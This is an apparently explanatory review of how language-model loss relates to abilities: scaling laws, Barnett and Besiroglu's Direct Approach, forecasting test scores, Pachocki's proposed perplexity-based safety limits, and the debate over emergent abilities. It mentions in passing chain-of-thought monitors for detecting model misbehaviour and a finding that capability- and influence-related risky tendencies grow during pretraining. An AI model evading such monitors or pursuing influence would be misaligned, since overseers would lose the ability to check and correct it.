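Most tokens in a large body of text are ordinary, so most of the loss comes from ordinary text. A skill might matter for one token in 10,000. If a model without the skill gives the right token a probability of 1%, and a model with it gives 90%, the skill lowers the loss by 4.5 nats on each of those tokens, or 0.00045 nats averaged over all the text. By the corrected formula, about 1.6% more compute would lower Chinchilla's loss by the same amount.

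This supports both sides of the argument. A model could gain an important ability while its average loss hardly changed, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that the model's abilities have stayed the same. But the loss could also fall a lot because the model got better at predicting ordinary text, without it ever gaining that ability.

The smooth average also hides differences between passages. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* contrasts the steady fall in loss over a whole body of text with the learning curves of individual passages. Researchers mostly can't predict when a model will learn a given token or whether the learning will last.

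Larger groups of text also improve at different rates. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, using between 10^18 and 10^20 operations per model. They then compared the losses on two kinds of text as compute grew. If F is the compute, the ratio of the two losses follows

G = γ × F^Δβ

where γ sets the size of the initial gap and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. A negative Δβ means that the weaker area is catching up, and a positive one means that it is falling further behind.

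On MMLU, the exam-style test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, the weaker subjects narrowed the gap with the stronger ones. With one of the datasets, a mixture of web pages and machine-written rephrasings, a hundredfold increase in compute cut the loss on humanities questions from 3.16 to about 1.61 and the loss on science and mathematics questions from 2.45 to 1.56. The gap between them therefore shrank from 0.71 to about 0.05. With a dataset of filtered web pages, the humanities trailed by 21% at the start and still trailed by 12% at the end.

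The gap in model performance between American English and other regional varieties narrowed for some varieties, widened for others and stayed the same for the rest. Performance tended to improve faster on varieties from places with more English-speaking internet users, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 depending on the dataset. Held and colleagues also tested for risky tendencies and found that those related to capability and influence grew during pretraining, while adversarial ones did not.

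The MMLU result supports the scaling hypothesis, because it suggests that general improvement extends to subjects that a dataset barely covers. The dialect result suggests that this has limits, and that scale helps most with what people write about most. An ability that rarely shows up in text could improve very slowly. But these models were small. GPT-4 used around 200,000 times as much training compute as the largest of them, so a gap that persists up to 10^20 operations might still close at larger scales.

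### The Direct Approach

In *The Direct Approach*, a 2023 analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried to infer from a model's loss, without using any benchmark, whether it could do human-level work. They asked how much text a model could write before a reader could tell that no human had written it.

A hypothetical judge reads a document one token at a time, knowing the exact probability that a person would write each token and the exact probability that the model would. A token that a person would be more likely to write than the model is evidence that a person wrote the document, and the amount of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If a person did write the document, the average evidence per token equals the model's loss minus the floor, which is the loss of a perfect predictor.

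The evidence adds up over the document. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats of evidence. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's gap is about 0.16 nats per token, so 14 tokens would be enough on average. Halving the gap would double the text the judge needs.

Real readers are not nearly this good, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the length by a slowdown factor. With a factor of 50, for example, a human judge would need about 700 tokens, or roughly a page, to tell Chinchilla's text from human writing.

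Barnett and Besiroglu's last step is to choose a task. They reason that a model could do much of a scientist's work if it could write whole scientific papers that a competent judge couldn't tell from real ones. The length of a paper then determines how small the gap must be, and a scaling law gives the training compute needed to reach it.

For a paper of 10,000 tokens and a slowdown factor of 50, the gap would have to shrink to 0.011 nats. That would take a training run of about 2×10^30 operations using the corrected Chinchilla constants, or about 3×10^32 using the published ones. For an ideal judge, it would take 6×10^39 operations using the corrected constants. If the largest runs reach 10^27 operations in 2027 and then grow fivefold a year, they will reach a little over 10^29 in 2030, well short of the lowest of these figures.

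The method is therefore very sensitive to the floor on the loss and the slowness of human judges, and nobody knows either number well. It also extends the scaling law far beyond any training run to date. Since it treats all text alike, it assumes that a small average gap means a small gap on scientific papers too. Web text contains few scientific papers, so a model could get close to the floor on average and still be bad at science.

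A model that can pass as a scientist may not be able to do science. An ideal judge would notice if a model's papers reported false results more often than real papers do, so a model could fool that judge only by getting its science right. A human judge with limited time could miss the difference. The slowdown factor may also be very different for spotting awkward prose than for spotting a made-up experiment.

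Barnett and Besiroglu regard their compute estimate as an upper bound, since an AI system might transform science without being able to imitate scientists. OpenAI's account of its recent models suggests they were right to allow for this. Pachocki writes in OpenAI's post on perplexity that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems that the company had been giving its models for more than a year. A model can do that without writing papers that could pass for a particular mathematician's. The Direct Approach is more useful for explaining why small differences in loss matter than for predicting when AGI will arrive. A difference of 0.01 nats per token is hardly noticeable in a sentence, but over 1,000 tokens the model with the lower loss gives the text a probability about 22,000 times higher.

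### Predicting test scores

Developers care about the link between loss and ability for a more practical reason: they want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success, in which the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI measured this loss on text from its own codebase, as in Pachocki's figures.

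OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, this time from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for every group except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. But the method works only if the small models solve each problem at least occasionally, so it could not have forecast an ability that they lacked altogether.

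Meta predicted Llama 3's benchmark scores in two steps, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024). It first trained small models with up to 10^22 operations and fitted a curve from compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to the share of questions answered correctly, using both the small models and the older Llama 2 models. On a set of school science questions, the two curves together slightly underestimated the score of the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained with 3.8×10^25 operations, about 3,800 times as many as it used for the largest of the small models.

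The second step requires models that already do fairly well, because small models score close to chance and their results don't reveal where the curve bends. Meta used its Llama 2 models for this. Held and colleagues fitted a curve for MMLU using their own small models and an 8-billion-parameter model, then checked it against models from other developers, including Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Loss also predicted accuracy well for these models, even though their developers had trained them on different data.

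Scores on multiple-choice tests are often hard to predict from scale. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five families of models on twelve such tests. The probability of the correct answer rose fairly predictably with compute. But the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, because a model gets the point only if it gives the right answer a higher probability than any of the others.

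Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.2 and the most likely wrong answer 0.1, so it is marked correct. A larger model might give the right answer 0.3 and the wrong one 0.4. Its loss on the right answer has fallen from 1.61 to 1.20, but it now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step in the calculation, from the loss on the right answer to the final score, weakened the relation with compute.

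The format of the question also matters. Held and colleagues scored MMLU in three ways. In the usual format, where the model picks a letter, the best accuracy was 82.0%, but compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss. When the model had to continue the question with the text of an answer, compute explained 68% of the variation, but the best accuracy fell to 57.7%. In a mixed format, which showed the lettered options and scored the letter and text together, compute explained 61% and the best accuracy was 81.3%. Held and colleagues conclude that many reports of erratic scaling come from how researchers set up their tests.

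That answer is incomplete, because a forecaster needs to know before seeing the large model's results which format will give a smooth trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. In the others, the scores jumped, fell, moved noisily or showed no clear trend. Small changes to the experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could turn one pattern into another.

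The two findings can be reconciled. MMLU averages over 57 subjects, which smooths out the irregularities of any one of them, while many tests in the wider literature are narrow, and small models score close to chance on them. Loss is a fairly reliable guide to whether the next model will be better overall, but a much poorer guide to whether it will be able to do one particular job.

A mapping from compute to scores can also go out of date. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest scores that models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute, after post-training with the methods of the day. They fitted curves to older models and tested them on later ones. Most of the curves held up, but in mathematical reasoning the best scores for a given amount of compute kept rising, so the old curve underestimated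 newer models.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a closer connection between loss and ability under more controlled conditions. They trained models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, so a small model trained for longer could match a bigger one. This is some of the best evidence that loss reflects ability and not just size. But the models all had the same architecture, tokenizer and body of training text, all of which differ between rival companies' models.

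### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki's November 2026 proposal relies on loss tracking ability well enough for companies to base safety limits on it. In OpenAI's post, he asks developers to agree on limits, measured by perplexity and other tests, that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. As an example of the progress needed, he mentions a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour.

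He considers the matter urgent because AI may soon speed up pretraining research. He thinks models could produce an "avalanche" of advances in that research as soon as 2027, much as they recently did in mathematics, and he doubts that safety research would keep up. He attributes the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in small part to automation. But he adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

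Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute does not. If a developer trains an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model may fall under the limit, but its perplexity will be the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a reply quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though he was not sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Perplexity also remains useful as models improve, unlike benchmarks, which become too easy. Pachocki notes that tests from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4.

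Comparing loss between different companies' models is harder because their software may split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives the word "freezer" a probability of 0.25. If the word is one token, its loss is 1.39 nats. If another developer's software splits it into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the word is just as likely, but the average loss per token is 0.69. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy try to correct for such differences. After the correction, they found that Meta's Llama Scout did substantially worse than models that use far fewer parameters for each token.

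OpenAI's curve may also have this problem. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o and may not have adjusted the figures. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, and progress after GPT-4 would look slower than it was. Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

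Microsoft has shown that companies' scores can be compared fairly. In the post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says that its score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokens and had permission to use the same test text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, however, reports that he said the companies' scores were not directly comparable. Microsoft's base model MAI-2 scored 0.819, which Suleyman puts in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, he suggests measuring the loss per byte of text instead of per token.

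Most outsiders have no access to that text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that third parties can't verify the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code. A public test set would solve this, but companies could then train on it, on purpose or by accident, which would raise their scores without improving their models.

Pachocki acknowledges that success at predicting code would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. If companies agreed to a binding limit on how well their models predict code, one of them could stay under it by training on less code while its model kept improving at everything else. To prevent that, regulators would need to test models on several kinds of text.

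PYMNTS also cites researchers at Google DeepMind, who warn that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. If many people repeat the same mistake, a good predictor of their writing will repeat it too.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity does not measure chain-of-thought reasoning, as Pachocki himself says. It measures how well a model predicts each token of existing text, without reasoning between tokens. Training a model to reason before it answers can make it far more capable without lowering its loss.

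A limit based on perplexity alone would have captured almost none of OpenAI's progress during the period when reasoning models arrived. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. In between, GPT-5 roughly doubled GPT-4's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten cognitive abilities. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023, soon after GPT-4's release, OpenAI got the first results that gave it confidence it could scale up the training of reasoning models.

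Pachocki can reply that GPT-4 already had the latent ability and that later training only drew it out. If so, a low loss shows what a model could do after more training. But regulators would still need other tests to find out what it can do now, and Pachocki's proposal allows for them.

Mowshowitz also questions whether the drop in loss caused the breakthroughs in mathematics. Almost everything about OpenAI's models was improving at the same time, including their post-training, so any two measures of progress would move together. The studies of small models give some reason to think the connection is more than a coincidence, because they hold other things fixed and still find that models with lower loss get higher scores. But no one outside OpenAI can run such an experiment on its largest models.

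Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code either. Pachocki expects perplexity to improve more slowly as models approach the floor, with each small gain then bringing a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, an observer could not tell from a flattening curve alone whether models had stopped improving or were about to improve a great deal.

The proposal also lacks key practical details. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the safety milestone or who would check that a company had met it. By 1 December, according to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,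 had suggested that the conditions for crossing the first limit should focus on whether people can monitor the models. They still had not settled how to enforce the limit.

In his one forecast, Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. If the fast pace of 2026 continued, a developer whose model had a loss of 0.76 would reach that range in about half a year. But Pachocki says he doesn't know what those capabilities will be, so almost any impressive result could seem to confirm his forecast.

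## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Developers can predict a large model's loss quite well, but not which abilities the model will have. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022), written mostly by Google researchers, collected dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones clearly did. It called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

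That conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the definition. Even if an ability is absent in small models, some other measurement of those models could predict when it will appear. Much of the later argument is about whether such a measurement exists.

### The evidence for jumps

The best-known example is GPT-3's performance on an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Accuracy stayed close to zero while training compute rose by several orders of magnitude, then climbed sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a family of Google models, showed the same pattern at 68 billion. On MMLU, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while versions with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

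Wei and colleagues listed the scale at which each ability first appeared. These are some of their cases:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written intermediate steps in eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9×10^19 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3×10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3×10^22 |
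| Benefiting from a chain of thought in mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3×10^23 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1×10^23 |
| Answering questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0×10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5×10^24 |

The full list has 137 entries, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

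The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test in the last row, which looked at first like evidence that scale was not enough. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's architecture or its training on next-token prediction, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. The 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM later beat chance, even though it also read text only from left to right. Reading in both directions was therefore not necessary to beat chance, although beating chance on a yes-or-no question is a modest achievement.

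The scales in the table also depend on how developers trained the models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, at 175 billion, and LaMDA, at 137 billion, had scored near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and a better way of splitting numbers into digits may explain the difference. Meta's LLaMA, with only 13 billion parameters, later outscored GPT-3 on MMLU. The most extreme case is in the first row of the table. After researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out intermediate steps, doing so began to help with eight-digit sums at 40 million parameters. GPT-3, without that training, needed more than 4,000 times as many parameters to start getting four- and five-digit sums right.

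### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

Their explanation starts from the smooth fall in loss. If a model's loss on each token of the correct answer is ℓ, the model gives each of those tokens a probability of p = e^(−ℓ). Suppose the answer is L tokens long and the test awards a point only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a point is

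p^L = e^(−Lℓ)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from row to row. The chance of a fully correct answer barely changes at first and then rises sharply, even though the model itself has not changed suddenly.

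Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model in the first row gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions and seeming to lack the ability. It would get about ten right on a test of 10,000 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, so they tested the idea on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits and every digit had to be right, accuracy jumped with scale. When the researchers instead scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each one, the models improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance, and that accuracy fell with answer length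 roughly as the formula predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models, so they turned to published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the original examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives a point only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those rules. It is more telling that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. They also deliberately produced jumps in small image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. As one network grew, its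 error in reconstructing pictures fell smoothly, but the number of "successful" reconstructions jumped when they defined success as an error below a chosen cutoff.

Chance may also explain some apparent jumps. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules per task and 10 model families. That makes nearly 90,000 combinations, and a few will look like jumps by luck.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' loss on the correct answers was falling while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the scoring rule was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks. The formula for long answers doesn't apply to those tasks, and the overall score jumps only if the right option becomes the most probable one on many questions at about the same scale.

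Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, not that language models can't have them. Their argument doesn't make strict scoring wrong, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out. Someone who needs the correct total of an invoice has no use for nine correct digits out of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues object to calling the ability unpredictable. If the chance of getting each token right is rising smoothly, a forecaster who can see this can use the formula to estimate roughly when whole answers will become reliable.

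### Thresholds that remain

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The best evidence for their view comes from the same experiments by Du and colleagues in which models with equal loss got about equal scores. On eight of the 12 tasks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, the GSM8K set of mathematical word problems, and two similar tests in Chinese.

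Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and the Chinese exam test with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, which might seem to support Schaeffer and colleagues. But a model that has no idea which of four options is right does best by giving each one a probability of 25%, for a Brier score of

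0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Before the threshold, the models' scores (lower is better) were no better than they would have been if the models had assigned equal probability to every possible answer. Their early improvement could therefore have come from learning to spread probability evenly, without learning any answers.

This result is only limited evidence that abilities appear suddenly. Du and colleagues did not try continuous measures on the mathematical problems, where a correct answer takes many steps and the scoring objection is strongest. Scores also rose gradually once the loss had passed the threshold, so the curve bends more than it jumps. The result is better evidence that improvement is hard to predict from scores, because a model's scores while it is guessing don't show how far away the bend is.

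Du and colleagues propose defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size. An ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition has an awkward consequence for the scaling hypothesis. With the amount of data fixed, the number of parameters needed to reach a loss threshold η is

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

where L∞ is the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach, and N₀ and α are constants. As η gets closer to L∞, the required size grows without limit. If an ability's threshold were below L∞, making the model larger would never produce it. Nobody knows whether the abilities that AGI still needs have thresholds within reach, and Du and colleagues warn that there may be no new ones at larger scales.

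The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens. Even when models are tested on the same text, those with the same loss can have different abilities. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, two series of open models that differ only in their training data. The V2 models began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the V1 models.

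### One ability behind many

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue that most of the claimed abilities are really in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the instructions and examples in a prompt. On this view, a larger model gets better at using the examples, so its scores rise on every task it already knew enough to do. It does not acquire arithmetic, word unscrambling and Persian question-answering separately.

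This would fit Wei and colleagues' first group of abilities, all of which they measured by giving a model a few examples in its prompt. Experiments by Snell and colleagues suggest the same thing. They fine-tuned models that were still guessing, often on only a few hundred examples of a task, and these models began to beat chance earlier in pretraining than prompted models did. The light training must have supplied some of what the prompted models lacked, such as a grasp of what the task was.

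But fine-tuned models had a threshold too, so understanding the task was probably not the only obstacle. Results from Du and colleagues also suggest this. Their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test that had much the same format as MMLU and also came with examples. The models could evidently use examples well before their MMLU scores began to rise. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is simply harder, since RACE provides the article that contains the answers and MMLU requires the model to know them already.

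### Training runs that differ only by chance

Plots of ability against scale usually show one training run at each size. The result of each run depends partly on chance, because the weights start at random values and the training examples come in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

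One task was addition. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers to see whether the models had learned a general method. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums fairly well and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually.

This can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose 20% of runs at one size score 90% and the rest score zero, and at the next size 60% of runs score 90%. The average score rises from 18% to 54%, but for a researcher who trains one model of each size, the most likely result is zero followed by 90%. Zhao and colleagues found that scores jumped in this way for some seeds and improved smoothly with size for others. The jumps are real for each model, because it has either learned the method or failed to, but the size at which a particular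 series jumps depends partly on luck.

To check whether strict scoring had created the two groups, they also replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The runs still split in two. There was also a true minimum size, since models with one or two layers never learned the longer sums, while some with three layers did. Most runs succeeded only once the models were larger still, so a plot with one run per size would overstate that minimum.

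A grammar experiment gives an example of the two groups. To turn "The cat that can swim has eaten" into a question, an English speaker moves the main auxiliary verb and asks "Has the cat that can swim eaten?" A model might instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which gives "Can the cat that swim has eaten?" Zhao and colleagues trained models on questions that fitted both rules, then tested them on new sentences where the rules give different answers. Models with three layers scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they applied the wrong rule every time.

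Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, replaced part of the final layers with random weights and trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, 80 versions of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not give answers in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, which is a much smaller difference than one in the knowledge MMLU is supposed to test. It remains unclear how much luck affects the abilities of a large model that is pretrained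 once from scratch.

### How smooth loss and sudden skills fit together

In the Qwen experiment, the versions' pretraining losses formed a single smooth cluster even though their MMLU results split into two. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how average loss can be smooth even if abilities appear suddenly. They suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned each one or not. Some quanta help predict many tokens and others very few. A well-trained model learns the most useful ones first, and a larger model also learns more of the less useful ones.

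If the usefulness of the skills follows a power law, so does the loss. In their formula, skill number k matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. After the model has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to n^−α.

Take α = 1, and suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss by 1 nat on the tokens that need it. Since the shares have to add up to 100%, the first skill matters for 61% of tokens, the tenth for 0.6% and the fiftieth for 0.024%, or about one token in 4,100. The removable loss then falls as follows:

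| Skills learned | Removable loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 |

Every tenfold increase in the number of skills learned cuts the removable loss by a factor of about ten, so the loss follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. Learning skill 50 lowers the average loss by only 0.00024 nats, but on the tokens that need the skill, the loss might fall from 1.2 to 0.2, which raises the probability of the right token from 30% to 82%. A test of only those tokens would show a jump, and if a test needed several skills at once, it would show no improvement until the model had learned the rarest of them.

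The model may also explain why scale brings rarer skills. If every skill takes up about the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger has room for ten times as many skills. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, a skill half as common in the training text needs twice as much text.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that meets these assumptions. Each of its 500 small puzzles asks whether three particular positions in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles appear in the training data much more often than others. As the researchers gave their networks more parameters or data, the average loss fell roughly along a power law, but the networks went abruptly from failing each puzzle to solving it. They mostly learned the common puzzles first.

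The pattern is less clear in real language. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, an open family with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single skill. On most, it dropped at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on many skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since both sudden and gradual improvement would then fit the theory.

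*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law of skills from more basic assumptions, but its model suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. If so, a skill would not appear suddenly at a particular scale, but it could seem to on a test that requires ten correct tokens in a row. The scoring objection and the theory of separate skills can therefore both be partly right.

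### Whether "emergence" is the right word

Wei and colleagues took the idea of emergence from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and compared the jumps to phase transitions, such as water freezing. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, calls the comparison "more than just a physics metaphor".

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) set a stricter standard for emergence in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a simpler, higher-level description can replace a detailed account of the parts. For example, temperature and pressure describe a gas without the need to track its molecules. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find the simpler internal organisation that produces the new behaviour. A surprising test score is not enough. The paper also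 distinguishes having many capabilities from intelligence, which it associates with doing more with less.

That sets a higher standard than either side of the scoring dispute used, and few studies of large models try to meet it. A model that replaced thousands of memorised sums with a general method of addition would be a good candidate, whether its score rose suddenly or gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) partly meets this standard. It accepts the scoring objection and uses continuous measurements of what happens inside small models instead of accuracy, but still reports abrupt changes. It is an open question whether something similar happens in the largest models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

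### What forecasters can and cannot predict

The practical problem for anyone planning or regulating the next model is predicting abilities that current models don't yet show at all. Snell and colleagues made the most direct attempt to do this.

Fine-tuning a model on a task moves the threshold to weaker models, and more examples move it further. So they fine-tuned many snapshots of a model, saved during pretraining, on different amounts of data, and found the loss at which each amount of data began to produce better scores. They fitted a curve to these thresholds:

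E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the loss at the threshold, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. They could estimate the loss at which a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning by extending the curve back to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

They tried this on MMLU, GSM8K, a test of common sense and a test of grammar. They fitted the curve using only models with 3 billion parameters, nearly all of them still at chance, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. When they used only earlier snapshots, the method still worked with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold on MMLU and GSM8K, and with about half on the other two tests.

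If the compute used in the largest training runs grows between 2.7 and 4 times a year, a fourfold lead gives 12 to 17 months of warning and a twofold lead gives six to eight months. Even that may be optimistic, because a forecast could be off by 0.1 nats and still count as a success. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer who has spent 10^22 operations would need about eight times as much compute to lower the loss by another 0.1 nats, so the error could be larger than the lead. Many of the actual errors were much smaller, however. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming scores from models with a thousandth of its compute, but only for problems that the small models could sometimes solve.

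Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. All three Llama 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, almost always failed at APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Their method predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

Forecasts like these should probably be stated as probabilities, given how much Zhao and colleagues' results varied with the random seed. Snell and colleagues had only one training run at each size, so a developer can't use their method to estimate how likely the next run is to be unlucky.

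They also don't know why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused anyway, or bring out an ability the model already had. If the ability was already there, a low score from prompting doesn't reliably show what a model could do, so a developer checking for dangerous abilities should fine-tune the model before concluding that it lacks them.

Forecasters can measure the probability of a correct answer in small models or fine-tune them on examples, but all of these methods require someone to have thought of the task and written a test for it. Wei and colleagues noted that developers had not deliberately trained their models for the tasks where jumps appeared, and that nobody knows everything a model can do from a prompt.

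## What chain-of-thought reasoning adds

Researchers discovered one of the most useful abilities of language models by changing the prompts they gave to already trained models. A large model that writes out intermediate steps solves many problems that it gets wrong when it answers straight away. Its weights are the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from what the model does with the extra text.

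### Why written steps help

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer can combine results from the layer below at every earlier position in the text, so the network does a lot of work in parallel. But the results of one layer can feed only into the layers above it. If a calculation has steps that each depend on the one before, a model with 100 layers has about 100 rounds to do it before it must produce its next token, however hard the question is.

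Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit. Each token the model writes joins the input, and the network processes it from the bottom layer up, which gives the calculation another 100 rounds.

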